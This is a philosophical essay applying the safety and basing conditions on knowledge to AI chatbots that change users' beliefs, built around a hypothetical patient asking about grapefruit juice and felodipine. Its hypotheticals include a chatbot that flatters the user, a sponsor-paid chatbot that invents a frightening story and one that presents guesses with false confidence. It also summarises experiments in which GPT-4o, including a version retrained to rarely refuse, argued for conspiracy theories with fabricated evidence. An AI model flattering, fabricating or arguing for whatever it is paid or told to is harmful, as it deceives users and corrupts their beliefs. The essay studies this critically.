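# Safety and basing as tests of whether an AI has changed a belief legitimately

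## Why a true belief can still have been produced in the wrong way

Many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, think that knowing something takes more than having a true belief about it. They require the belief to be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Many also require the person to hold the belief for reasons that support it. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it the basing relation, or basing.

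The safety and basing conditions grew out of thought experiments about clocks, barns and juries, but they might also help assess how AI changes beliefs. People now ask chatbots about their health and their politics, and the answers change what they believe. Some of those changes look like ordinary learning and others look like manipulation, and the two conditions might tell them apart. No single paper seems to have fully worked out how to apply them to AI. Much of the application is inferred from older work on knowledge, and only part of it rests on experiments.

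### Mara and the grapefruit juice

Mara, a hypothetical patient, takes felodipine for high blood pressure. She asks a chatbot whether she can take her tablet with grapefruit juice. The chatbot says no, and she believes it.

The answer is true. Many drugs partly break down in the small intestine with the help of an enzyme called CYP3A4. Grapefruit juice can block that enzyme, so more of the drug enters the blood and stays there longer, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*. The review *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* summarises a trial by Lown and colleagues in which a single glass of the juice raised total exposure to felodipine to 267% of what it was with water, and the peak level to 345%. The combination lowers blood pressure more than felodipine alone and makes a sudden drop on standing up more common.

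But the right answer depends on the tablet. Harvard Health's *Grapefruit and medication* lists felodipine among the calcium channel blockers (a class of blood-pressure drugs) that the juice boosts substantially, and it lists others that have little or no interaction with the juice. If Mara's doctor had prescribed one of those, "no" would have been wrong.

There are several ways in which she might have come by her true belief.

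In the sound-argument version, the chatbot is reliable about medicines. It asks Mara which tablet she takes, explains how the juice affects the enzyme, and answers no. If she had named a tablet that the juice doesn't affect, it would have answered yes. Mara follows the explanation and believes the answer because of it.

In the lucky-guess version, the system has no usable information about felodipine, and its "no" is about as reliable as a coin toss. Mara can't tell this from the screen. The answer has the same confident tone as dozens of earlier ones, which were right whenever she checked, so she has a decent reason to trust it.

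In the flattery version, the system is again reliable and its explanation correct, but the reply opens by telling Mara that she asks sharper questions than most doctors. She is pleased, skips the explanation, and believes the answer because she has warmed to the system.

In the paid version, a company that sells a rival breakfast drink has paid the chatbot's developer to put people off grapefruit juice. The chatbot would answer no whatever tablet she named. It supports the answer with a made-up story about a man whose heart stopped at breakfast, and she believes the answer because of the story.

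In all four cases, Mara ends up with the same true belief and takes her tablet with water. A test that checked only whether she was right would pass her every time. Developers test AI models in roughly the same way, and on such tests a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound argument. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that the dominant style of evaluation compares a model's final answer with the correct label without systematically checking whether the model should have answered at all.

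Mara's own impression is not much help either. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) study cases in which people let an AI system form a belief for them. Their first condition for such a case is that the person holds the belief because of the system's output. They point out that she can meet this condition and still feel that she made up her own mind, because it concerns where the belief came from, not what she notices about it. This is a conceptual point, not an experimental result, but it fits Mara well. In the flattery version, she would probably report, sincerely, that the explanation persuaded her.

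### Stopped clocks and other lucky truths

A belief can be true without being knowledge. Bertrand Russell gave a standard example in 1948, which OpenStax's *Knowledge* reproduces. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, and happens to look at the moment when it shows the right time. He gets a true belief about the time, but nobody would say that he knows it.

If the clock has always been dependable, the man is also justified in trusting it. This is a problem for the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made it famous. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets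 the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and he had strong evidence for it, but the evidence was about Jones's pocket, and the conclusion is true because of the coins in his own. Philosophers now call any example with this structure a Gettier case. Such examples are much older than the name. *The Analysis of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, around 770, in which a thirsty traveller sees a mirage and then finds real water under a rock at the same spot.

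Mara's lucky-guess version is a Gettier case like the clock example, except that she relies on a chatbot. She has good reason to trust the answer, and the answer is true, but her reason is unconnected to its being true. Something close to this happens with real language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a model that recommended a change to a piece of code called jacobi-2d. The change did make the program faster, but not through better use of the processor's cache, as the model's explanation had said. The paper classes this as epistemic luck. It is a milder fault than deciding by coin toss, since the recommendation may have reflected a real pattern in the training data, but anyone who accepted it because of the explanation would have been right for the wrong reason.

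Luck does not always prevent knowledge. Researchers found the grapefruit interaction by accident. *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin* recounts that a 1989 study of alcohol and felodipine used the juice only to hide the taste of the alcohol. The researchers were lucky to come across the evidence, but once they had followed it up, it was no accident that their conclusion was true. In Russell's case and Gettier's, the luck comes later and does prevent knowledge, because the person's evidence leads to a true belief only by accident.

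Safety is an attempt to say what that damaging luck is. A belief's safety is in doubt if the method by which the person formed it leads to a false belief in a close world, meaning a situation similar to the actual one that could easily have come about. Formal versions of safety differ mainly over whether they tolerate any error in close worlds. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the condition to the man with the stopped clock, who could easily have looked a few minutes earlier and been wrong. Mara's belief in the lucky-guess version fails in the same way, because her doctor could easily have prescribed a different tablet and the coin toss could have come out "no" for that one as well.

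A belief can seem too lucky to be knowledge even when the person's reasoning contains no false step. In a well-known case, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes that he sees a barn. His eyes work and he assumes nothing false, but he could easily have been looking at a façade. Safety therefore explains why his belief seems too lucky. A ban on false steps would only cover cases like those of Russell's man, who falsely assumes that the clock is running, and Mara, who falsely assumes that the system had something to go on.

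Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity, an older relative of safety, as a condition on knowledge in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. The test is whether the person still holds the belief in the nearest world where it is false, however far away that world is. Mara's belief in the paid version is not sensitive, because if her tablet had been one that the juice does not affect, she would have heard the same story about the man at breakfast and believed the same thing.

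A belief can be safe without being sensitive if the situation in which it would be false is remote. Suppose Mara also believes that nobody has secretly replaced her chatbot with a perfect imitation that lies to her. She would still believe this if somebody had replaced it, so her belief is not sensitive. But if there was never any real prospect of a swap, the belief is safe. Examples like this have turned most epistemologists against sensitivity. The standard complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that on plausible assumptions a sensitivity condition implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Sensitivity may still be useful for judging persuasion, where "it would have told her that anyway" is a natural objection to a paid adviser, even if sensitivity isn't the right test of what she knows.

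### Having reasons and believing for them

A belief can pass the safety test and still be held for the wrong reason. In the flattery version, the system is reliable and would have given the right answer about whichever tablet Mara named. Her belief could not easily have been false, but the reason she holds it is a bad one.

The basing test identifies true beliefs that are held for the wrong reasons. According to *The Epistemic Basing Relation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is based on a reason exactly when the person holds the belief for that reason. A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different one. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* gives the example of two jurors who have both followed a murder trial closely and so have the same strong evidence that the defendant, Mansour, is guilty, as in fact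 he is. The evidence leads Miss Knowit to believe he is guilty, but Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious, so only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

Epistemologists call this the difference between propositional and doxastic justification. A person has propositional justification for a claim when she has good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not she does. Her belief has doxastic justification when she holds it in the right way, which most philosophers take to include holding it for those reasons. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, give the plainest case, in which somebody has excellent reasons for a belief but adopts it on a whim. They also note some disagreement, for example over whether a person's awareness of where her limbs are needs any basis. Beliefs formed in conversation, like Mara's, are less likely to be exceptions.

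Mara in the flattery version is in the same position as Miss Not. The account of the enzyme on Mara's screen gives her a good reason to believe the answer, but she believes it for a different reason, the compliment. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the one a belief is based on. Some look to what caused the belief, and others to what the person takes to support it. On either view the compliment is a bad basis, because it bears at most on her cleverness, not on felodipine.

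The four versions then fall into four different cells:

| | Well based | Badly based |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Sound argument: she believes because of a correct explanation from a reliable system | Flattery: the system is reliable, but she believes because of the compliment |
| **Unsafe** | Lucky guess: she relies on a good track record, but this answer was a coin toss | Paid system: she believes because of an invented story, and would have heard it whatever her tablet |

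The cases fit this neatly partly because their details were chosen to make them fit, and small changes can alter whether a belief counts as safe or well based. Suppose the paid system had given Mara the correct explanation of the enzyme instead of the story about the man at breakfast, and she had believed for that reason. Her belief would then be well based. It is harder to say whether it would be safe, because that depends on what the system would have argued about another tablet and whether she would have seen through it. In the flattery case, safety depends on how her method is described. Her belief counts as safe if her method was accepting what this reliable chatbot tells her, but it looks much less safe if her method was believing whoever flatters her, since she could easily have met a less accurate flatterer.

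### Legitimate influence and knowledge

Philosophers designed safety and basing as conditions on knowledge, so these conditions apply primarily to Mara's belief, whereas legitimacy applies to the influence that changed it. The influence is legitimate if the way the system changed her belief is a proper way to change somebody's mind. How to define the opposite, manipulation, is a separate dispute.

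The contrast between persuading people and giving them knowledge goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*. Socrates says that orators and lawyers persuade people without teaching them, "making them have whatever opinion they like". He then imagines judges who did not witness a robbery but reach the correct verdict from hearsay. In Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation, they have judged without knowledge, "though they are rightly persuaded". This weakly suggests that the persuasion was good even though it did not produce knowledge, but "rightly" may mean only that the verdict was correct.

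Suppose an honest chatbot passes on to Mara the felodipine entry from a respected reference book, but a printer's error has swapped that entry with another drug's, which happens to carry the same warning. Her belief that the juice is a problem is true by accident, so she doesn't know it, but the chatbot did nothing improper. Now suppose instead that the invented story about the man at breakfast frightens her into reading the leaflet in the box, and she believes the warning because of what the leaflet explains. She knows the juice is a problem, and her belief is safe and well based, but the system lied to get her to read it.

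Where a case falls in the table is therefore evidence about legitimacy, but it does not settle the question. The lucky guess is the clearest example. Mara lacks knowledge in that version, but the system wronged her by presenting the guess as confidently as answers based on real information, not by guessing alone. If it had said it was guessing, she could have called a pharmacist before breakfast.

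## The safety condition applied to beliefs formed from AI output

When Mara's chatbot was only guessing, her belief was plainly unsafe. Most chatbots do much better than a coin toss, and when a system is usually right, whether a belief based on its output is safe depends on how strictly one reads "could not easily have been false". The three best-known defenders of the safety condition, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, read this phrase differently.

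### Three versions of safety

Sosa's version, from 1999, is the simplest. A belief is safe if the person would not hold it without its being true. With B(p) for "she believes that p" and an arrow for "if this were so, that would be so", safety is B(p) → p, and sensitivity is not-p → not-B(p). Sensitivity is the contrapositive of safety, but the two are not equivalent, because a claim about what would have happened can be true when its contrapositive is false. In an example the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from David Lewis, Boris stayed away from a party only to avoid Olga. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have stayed at home too, because in that case he would have gone.

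Under Sosa's safety condition, a belief is unsafe if there is even one close world in which the believer holds it and it is false. Errors about other propositions don't count.

Williamson is just as strict about the number of errors, and he also counts errors about other propositions. On his view, someone knows that p only if, in every close case where she believes something close to p on a basis close to her actual one, that belief is true. The Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Pat, who pulls cards out of a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card has "oranges are fruits" on it, and the second has "America is a province of Australia". Pat's belief about oranges could not easily have been false, but it is unsafe on this wider view because the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else.

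Williamson also thinks nobody can apply the safety condition without already having some idea of who knows what. Whether two cases are close enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say the person knows. If he is right, safety can't serve as an independent test of what a chatbot has done to Mara's beliefs, at least in the hard cases.

Pritchard thinks safety can help define knowledge without circularity. He bases his version on an account of luck. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone missed by a metre, because the world in which the bullet hits is closer. So Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all the very close worlds, and in most of the other close worlds, where the person forms it in the same way. He first limited the condition to a single proposition, and later extended it to any belief the person would form on the same basis.

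### A version for AI answers

These parts can be combined into a condition for beliefs that people take from AI systems:

Suppose a person forms a belief by accepting an AI system's answer to a question. Her belief is safe if she accepts only true answers in all the very close worlds, and most of the other close worlds, where she asks the system that question or a neighbouring one in the same way.

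The wording combines ideas from several sources, none of which gives this exact definition. The tolerance for more distant errors comes from Pritchard. The neighbouring questions draw partly on Williamson's close propositions and partly on Hirvelä's *Global Safety*, which ties safety to the question the person is trying to answer. What counts as "in the same way" depends on how we describe her method, and choosing that description is difficult. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

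The condition covers only the answers Mara would accept. If the system declined to answer, or gave an answer so odd that she would reject it, she would form no false belief, so that possible world would not count against the safety of her belief.

At least four things could easily have been different when Mara asked about her tablet:

- **The facts.** Her doctor could have prescribed another drug.
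- **The wording of the prompt.** She could have left out the drug's name, or asked "juice is fine with this, right?"
- **The sampled answer.** A language model usually builds its answer piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.
- **The model version.** Developers replace their models, and a company may send some users to a newer or cheaper one.

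What the system's owner had told it to argue could also have been different, but that raises separate questions about the persuader's dispositions.

The older thought experiments mostly vary the facts. The best model for the other three is a case that Hirvelä adapts from Alvin Goldman. Tom feels feverish and picks a thermometer at random from a box. It correctly reads 38.2 °C, but every other thermometer in the box is broken. If we hold fixed the thermometer Tom used, he could not easily have been wrong. Yet he doesn't seem to know his temperature, since he could easily have picked a broken one. A sampled answer is rather like a thermometer from that box. If we held fixed the exact answer Mara received, her belief would count as safe however erratic the system was.

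An invented example shows how the versions differ. Suppose a tester writes 100 wordings of Mara's question that she might have typed and puts them to four AI systems. Ten are very close to hers, differing only by a comma or a swapped word, and the other ninety are less close. Mara would believe any answer she received.

| Imaginary system | False answers, 10 nearest wordings | False answers, other 90 | Verdict if no error is allowed | Verdict if a few distant errors are allowed |
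|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Safe | Safe |
| B | 0 | 3 | Unsafe | Safe |
| C | 1 | 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| D | 4 | 36 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Systems B and C both get 97 of the 100 right, so their accuracy scores don't distinguish them. But with system C, a misplaced comma could have left Mara with a false belief. The strict reading seems too demanding, because anyone who tries enough wordings will probably find one that even an excellent system gets wrong or a pharmacist mishears.

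Suppose a fifth system, like the paid one, answers "no" to every question about grapefruit juice. It gets 100 out of 100, because the juice interacts with felodipine however Mara words the question. If the tester rewrites 40 of the questions to name a tablet that the juice doesn't affect, the system gets those 40 wrong, which reveals a fault that a test varying only the wording would have missed.

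### Truths that could not have been otherwise

The system that always answers "no" does well on the first test because the interaction between felodipine and grapefruit juice is a stable fact. Necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, are the extreme case. They are true in every possible world, so nobody can believe one falsely in a close world. Hirvelä gives the example of Paige, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces answers at random. It shows the right answer, 156. Paige's belief is safe on any version of the safety condition that applies only to that proposition, but she surely doesn't know the answer.

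Suppose a chatbot convinces a pupil that 91 is not prime by confidently telling him that no number ending in 1 is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the conclusion is true and could not have been false. If only errors about 91 count, the pupil's belief is safe. But he might just as easily have asked about 101, which is prime, and the same false rule would have misled him.

Pritchard's first response was to restrict the condition to propositions that could have been false. Hirvelä objects that this leaves the same problem for ordinary facts, and cites a case from John Greco. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Evolution has made every frog in the area green, and frogs from elsewhere could not easily have got there. Fred's belief is true in all the close worlds, but he doesn't know the frog's colour by looking at it. Mara's belief about felodipine has the same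 structure when it comes from a system that always answers "no". So the condition has to cover neighbouring propositions for ordinary facts as well as for arithmetic.

It is harder to say which neighbouring beliefs count. In another of Hirvelä's cases, Sofia points at an apple in a bowl where all the other fruits are plastic replicas. If only beliefs about apple-like objects count, her belief is safe, even though she could easily have pointed at a plastic persimmon. If every belief formed by sight counts, a man surrounded by barn façades can't know that a rock is a rock, because he would mistake the façades for barns. Hirvelä counts only beliefs that answer the question the person is trying to settle and that the person would form using the same reliable ability. Sofia wants to know what is in the bowl, so a belief about the persimmon counts. It would not count if she only wanted to know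 whether there was a bowl on the table.

This works well for erratic sources such as Paige's calculator, but less well for sources that consistently give the same answer. If the pupil's question is only whether 91 is prime, the chatbot's rule gives him the true answer every time. Hirvelä could reply that following a bogus rule is not a reliable ability, but the pupil may think of himself as trusting a good tutor, which often is a reliable ability. The adapted condition therefore includes neighbouring questions, which makes it somewhat vague. Whether 101 is prime is clearly a neighbouring question and the date of the French Revolution clearly isn't, but many cases will fall in between.

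Roland and Cogburn (2024) argue in *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* that widening the condition is not enough, because Pritchard's full account of knowledge still fails here, even when he presents safety as protection against risk instead of luck.

### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard has also applied the safety condition to chatbots. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), he grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it gives accurate answers with high probability. He argues that we still can't gain knowledge by trusting it, because knowledge requires safety, and a source can be reliable without being safe.

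He asks the reader to imagine a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but few people would trust it. He thinks this explains why jumpers carry a reserve. The main parachute seldom fails, but a jumper with two could not easily be left without a working one. The 99% figure is illustrative and does not measure the reliability of any AI system.

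Pritchard's second comparison is with a lottery. Someone who believes her ticket has lost, purely because the odds of winning are so low, is almost certain to be right. But he argues that she doesn't know it has lost, because it would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the newspaper takes so much care over the numbers that it could not easily print the wrong ones.

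Pritchard then has to show that a chatbot's answer is more like the bet on long odds than like the newspaper. His main evidence is hallucination, the tendency of these systems to present invented facts and non-existent sources as real. A chatbot usually withdraws such a claim as soon as the user objects. He thinks a confused expert wouldn't behave this way, and a liar would be more likely to stick to the story. He concludes that the system is fundamentally unconcerned with truth, which he calls "epistemic indifference", a term borrowed from Johan Fredrikzon. The system defaults to true answers because it was trained to imitate experts, but it can easily produce false ones too. He adds that image-describing systems may get one picture right and badly misdescribe another that looks identical to a human.

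The image example is probably Pritchard's best evidence, because it bears directly on closeness. A tiny change in the input changes the answer from true to false. But his source is a 2019 paper, and the example shows only that some answers are this fragile. The argument from indifference is weaker. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer, since neither believes what it presents, yet people learn the temperature from thermometers. The quick retractions are ambiguous. If a chatbot gives up false claims more readily than true ones, it has some sensitivity to the truth, but if it gives up both equally readily, it may just be deferring to the user.

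Error rates would not settle the question either way. Pritchard gives none for current models, and a very low rate for a model of late 2026 would not refute him, just as the 99% figure doesn't make the parachute safe. He needs evidence that the correct answers could easily have been wrong. One could look for it by repeating a question many times with trivial changes, as in Mara's case, and seeing whether the answer flips. The results might well differ between a drug interaction listed in every standard reference and the page number of an obscure article, so a single verdict on generative AI as a whole looks too coarse.

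Rare errors also need not be close possibilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a newspaper reader is more likely to meet a misprint than to hold the winning lottery ticket, yet Pritchard treats the misprint as the more remote possibility. If he can say this of newspapers, someone else can say the same of a chatbot whose few errors occur only when the question is garbled.

But as the Encyclopedia also observes, a glitch in a typesetting machine seems to require less of a change to the world than seven lottery balls landing on exactly the right numbers, so it isn't obvious that the misprint is more remote. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that Pritchard's treatment of the lottery fails, and that the problem threatens any account of safety that requires a belief to stay true across close worlds. Sampling makes the reply even harder to defend for a chatbot.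 If the system had one chance in a hundred of drawing a false answer to Mara's exact question, then the world in which she gets that answer differs from ours only in the result of a random draw, much as if a few lottery balls had fallen differently. So the reply is more convincing for errors that need unusual circumstances than for errors that sampling could produce at any moment.

Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, separates safety from probability altogether. One of his arguments is that if a man is safe from X's bullets, from Y's, and from everybody else's, then he is safe from bullets. This would not follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", since small risks add up. Suppose Mara accepts 100 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For Williamson, safety means no risk, that is, no error in any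 close world. He allows that an event that goes against a trend may happen only in remote worlds even if its probability isn't zero. Beliefs formed from the output of a system that makes only freak errors might therefore be safe, though he still denies that anyone can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose.

Pritchard's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI, and that a user who is alert to hallucinations and checks what she reads can have a safe basis for her belief. If Mara compares the answer with the leaflet in the box, she no longer relies on the chatbot alone. The three false answers from system C would then do no harm, provided that the leaflet contradicted them and she believed the leaflet. The check must be independent, however. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure achieves little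 if the cause of the first error would also produce a second.

If Pritchard is right about users who don't check, safety loses much of its value as a test of influence. Mara's belief would be unsafe even in the sound-argument version, because she takes the chatbot's word for what the enzyme does. It would also be unsafe in the paid version, so the condition would not separate the honest explanation from the invented story. Safety can help tell them apart only if some systems, on some questions, could not easily have misled her.

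### Honest error

A safe belief has to be true. The actual world is the closest world to itself, so a false belief is false in a close world. Pritchard's version of the condition tolerates errors in distant worlds but not in very close ones, so it also rules out false beliefs.

This makes safety an awkward test of influence. Suppose the printer's error in the honest chatbot's reference book had swapped in the entry for a drug that has no interaction with the juice. The chatbot would behave exactly as before, but Mara's belief would be false and therefore unsafe. Even if the chatbot gave better arguments, describing several careful trials, pointing out their weaknesses and encouraging her to ask a pharmacist, her belief would still be unsafe if the trials had happened to mislead everyone.

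One remedy is to judge the type of influence instead of the single belief. Passing on what a respected reference book says, and naming the book, leads people to true beliefs in most close cases, because printers seldom swap entries. Inventing a frightening story doesn't lead people to true beliefs in most close cases, because the story persuades them just as well when the conclusion is false. On this test, honestly repeating the misprint passes and the paid system's invented story fails, even though only the paid system left Mara with a true belief.

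Piller (2019) offers some support for this change of focus in *Beware of Safety*. Piller argues that epistemologists have confused the safety of a belief with a believer's being safe from error, and that only the second matters to people who want the truth. In one example, a man looks at his watch on the morning of his wedding and sees that it is ten to nine. The ceremony starts at nine. He very much wants to get the time right, whatever it is, but he doesn't want his belief to be true, either in the actual world or in close worlds. Piller compares this to buying shoes, where people look for shoes that fit their feet, not feet that fit the shoes.

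For Mara, this means asking whether the conversation has put her in a position to be right about grapefruit juice whichever tablet she has. Defenders of safety could reply that a person who wants to know something need not want every condition that knowledge requires. Even if that reply saves safety as a condition on knowledge, Piller's question seems the better one to ask about a chatbot's influence.

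Judging by type also has a problem, which is that the verdict depends on how the type is described. If a system is honest almost all the time and lies to Mara once, its influence on her passes when the type is "answers from this system" and fails when the type is "lies". The test also has to allow some error, because any honest but fallible way of informing people will mislead somebody in a close world. It therefore seems sensible to judge the single belief when asking whether Mara knows something, and the type of influence when asking whether the system treated her properly.

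*Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief* (Whiting, 2018) introduces a second notion of safety that uses epistemically possible worlds, roughly the ways things might be for all the person knows. Whiting applies it to justification as well as knowledge. Since false beliefs can be justified, a notion of this kind might capture what is good about Mara's false belief itself when an honest source has misled her.

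### Whether knowledge needs safety

Some philosophers think people can know things they believe unsafely. *Unsafe knowledge* (Comesaña 2005) gives a well-known example, which the chapter *Safety* in *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge* examines at length. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house down the left-hand road, and Judy stands at the crossroads to direct the guests. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to send him left like everyone else and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. One guest seriously considers dressing as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him to go left. He seems to know where the party is, but he could easily have come in the costume, heard the same words and been wrong.

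The chapter replies that once the guest has decided against the costume, the worlds in which he arrives wearing it are no longer close, so his belief is safe after all. If he had decided by tossing a coin, those worlds would still be close, but we would also be much less inclined to say that he knows. This reply handles both cases well, but it relies on intuitions about which worlds are close, and the chapter concedes that these intuitions are open to dispute.

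In a harder case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, someone drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. The person beside her, who has just won the lottery, would have spitefully added a tasteless toxin to the glass if the ticket had lost. Neta and Rohrbaugh think the drinker knows her water is pure, even though she could easily have been wrong. Williamson agrees that she knows, but he says her belief is safe, because drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water are different bases for a belief. Hirvelä thinks the belief is unsafe and that she doesn't know. He objects that if the toxin changes the basis, so should replacing a real barn with a façade, and Williamson would then have to give up the usual verdict about the barns.

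A similar dispute concerns Tomas Bogardus's example of an extremely reliable clock that was working when somebody consulted it but could have been malfunctioning. Pritchard replies that we should hold fixed the person's actual evidence, which came from a working clock. *Is Safety in Danger?* (Broncano-Berrocal 2014) also concludes that the belief is safe, because the method includes some facts outside the person's head. But if the working clock is part of the method, it is hard to see why Tom's working thermometer isn't part of his, in which case Tom would know his temperature.

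These cases matter most for the model version, the fourth item on the list of things that vary. Suppose the developer had planned to install a faulty update the morning Mara asked her question, and postponed it only because an engineer was ill. Mara used the old model, which was sound. Her belief is unsafe if the version varies across close worlds, but it may well be safe if we hold the version fixed. Either way, the faulty model had no effect on her, and it is hard to see how it could make the old model's influence improper. Sosa himself no longer thinks that knowledge requires safety. A near miss with a faulty update is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot changed someone's mind improperly. The evidence would be much stronger if the model Mara actually used had changed its answer when she moved a comma.

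## What the AI would have argued had the facts or its instructions been different

Suppose the paid system gives Mara the correct explanation of the enzyme instead of its invented story, in the same words an honest system would have used. Her belief is still unsafe if the system would have talked her out of the juice just as easily had her doctor prescribed a tablet that the juice doesn't affect.

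Unlike a clock or thermometer, an AI system can choose its output for its effect on the user. So a safety test for beliefs that come from persuasion has to cover what the system would say or argue if the facts, its instructions or the user were different.

### Two invented persuaders

Call the claim at issue p. If an AI convinces somebody of p, that is evidence for p only if

Pr(persuaded of p given p) > Pr(persuaded of p given not-p).

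The larger the first probability is relative to the second, the better the evidence. This applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to somebody's being persuaded. It is an adaptation of safety for AI persuaders, not a definition from the literature, and it compares probabilities, whereas Sosa and Williamson look for errors in close worlds. But it makes it possible to quantify the complaint "it would have told her that anyway".

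Take a listener who starts with a credence of 0.5 in p, a credence being a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. All the numbers here are invented. The first persuader convinces her of p with probability 0.6 if p is true and 0.6 if p is false. Given that it has convinced her, the probability of p is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5.

She has changed her mind and is no more likely to be right. The second persuader convinces her with probability 0.6 if p is true and 0.2 if p is false:

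(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Anyone who watched the two systems argue only for true claims would find them equally persuasive. Making the first system better at its task would not help, because the answer at 0.9 against 0.9 is still 0.5.

The figure of 0.2 could come about in more than one way. If nobody comes to believe p from a system that argues against it, each probability is the chance that the system argues for p multiplied by the chance that the listener accepts the argument. The first persuader always argues for p. The second always does so when p is true, but only a third of the time when p is false. If the listener accepts 60% of the arguments she hears, good or bad, the second persuader gives 0.6 when p is true and 0.2 when it is false, and the difference between the two persuaders is due entirely to when they argue for p. But a system that always argued for p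 would also give 0.6 and 0.2 if she accepted 60% of its arguments for true claims and only 20% of its arguments for false ones. A listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones is therefore much less likely to be misled by a system that will argue for anything.

Armstrong described the extreme case in a comment under a short post, *Hacking humans* (2017). If an AI can, under some conditions, convince any human of any belief, the process is unlikely to track the truth. He was explaining why a calm conversation with an AI might worry people who see nothing wrong with calm conversation. He suggested that people distinguish methods of persuasion partly by how well they work, and that an AI might get the results of brainwashing through a quiet chat. A clear proof also convinces nearly everyone who follows it, so a method is suspect if it works equally well for false conclusions, not simply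 because it is effective.

### One model told to argue either side

Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) quotes the cryptographer Wei Dai, who expected systems that would take any conclusion and a target audience and return the most convincing arguments. This was mostly speculation at the time, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that something close to it now exists.

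The researchers asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. A random half then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for the theory, and the other half with one instructed to argue against it. In most of the studies, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The conversations typically lasted about five minutes, and afterwards everyone rated their belief again.

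The first three studies, with 2,724 participants, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers preregistered the first two and treat the third, which repeated the second with a new prompt, as exploratory. Study 1 used a version of the model that they had retrained to almost never refuse. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The rise and the fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount. Study 2 used the standard model, whose safeguards made almost no difference. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

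In Study 1, arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. This suggests that the truth had an advantage that doesn't show in the averages. But people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the other chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. How strong an argument seems to a listener is evidently a poor guide to whether the system was trying to mislead her.

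Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then got a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that was given the whole earlier conversation and rebutted each false claim in it. In Study 1 belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2 it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below. This suggests that such influence can be undone, at least immediately afterwards. It also fits the view that these people would follow whichever chatbot they had talked to last, though they had a better reason to believe the second one, because the notice had warned them about the first.

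None of these numbers can be used directly in the formula. A mean rise of 13.6 points could come from small shifts in many people or large shifts in a few, and it doesn't give the share who ended up persuaded. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the experiment varied the instructions but hardly varied the facts. It therefore can't show how readily the same chatbot would have convinced people of true conspiracy theories.

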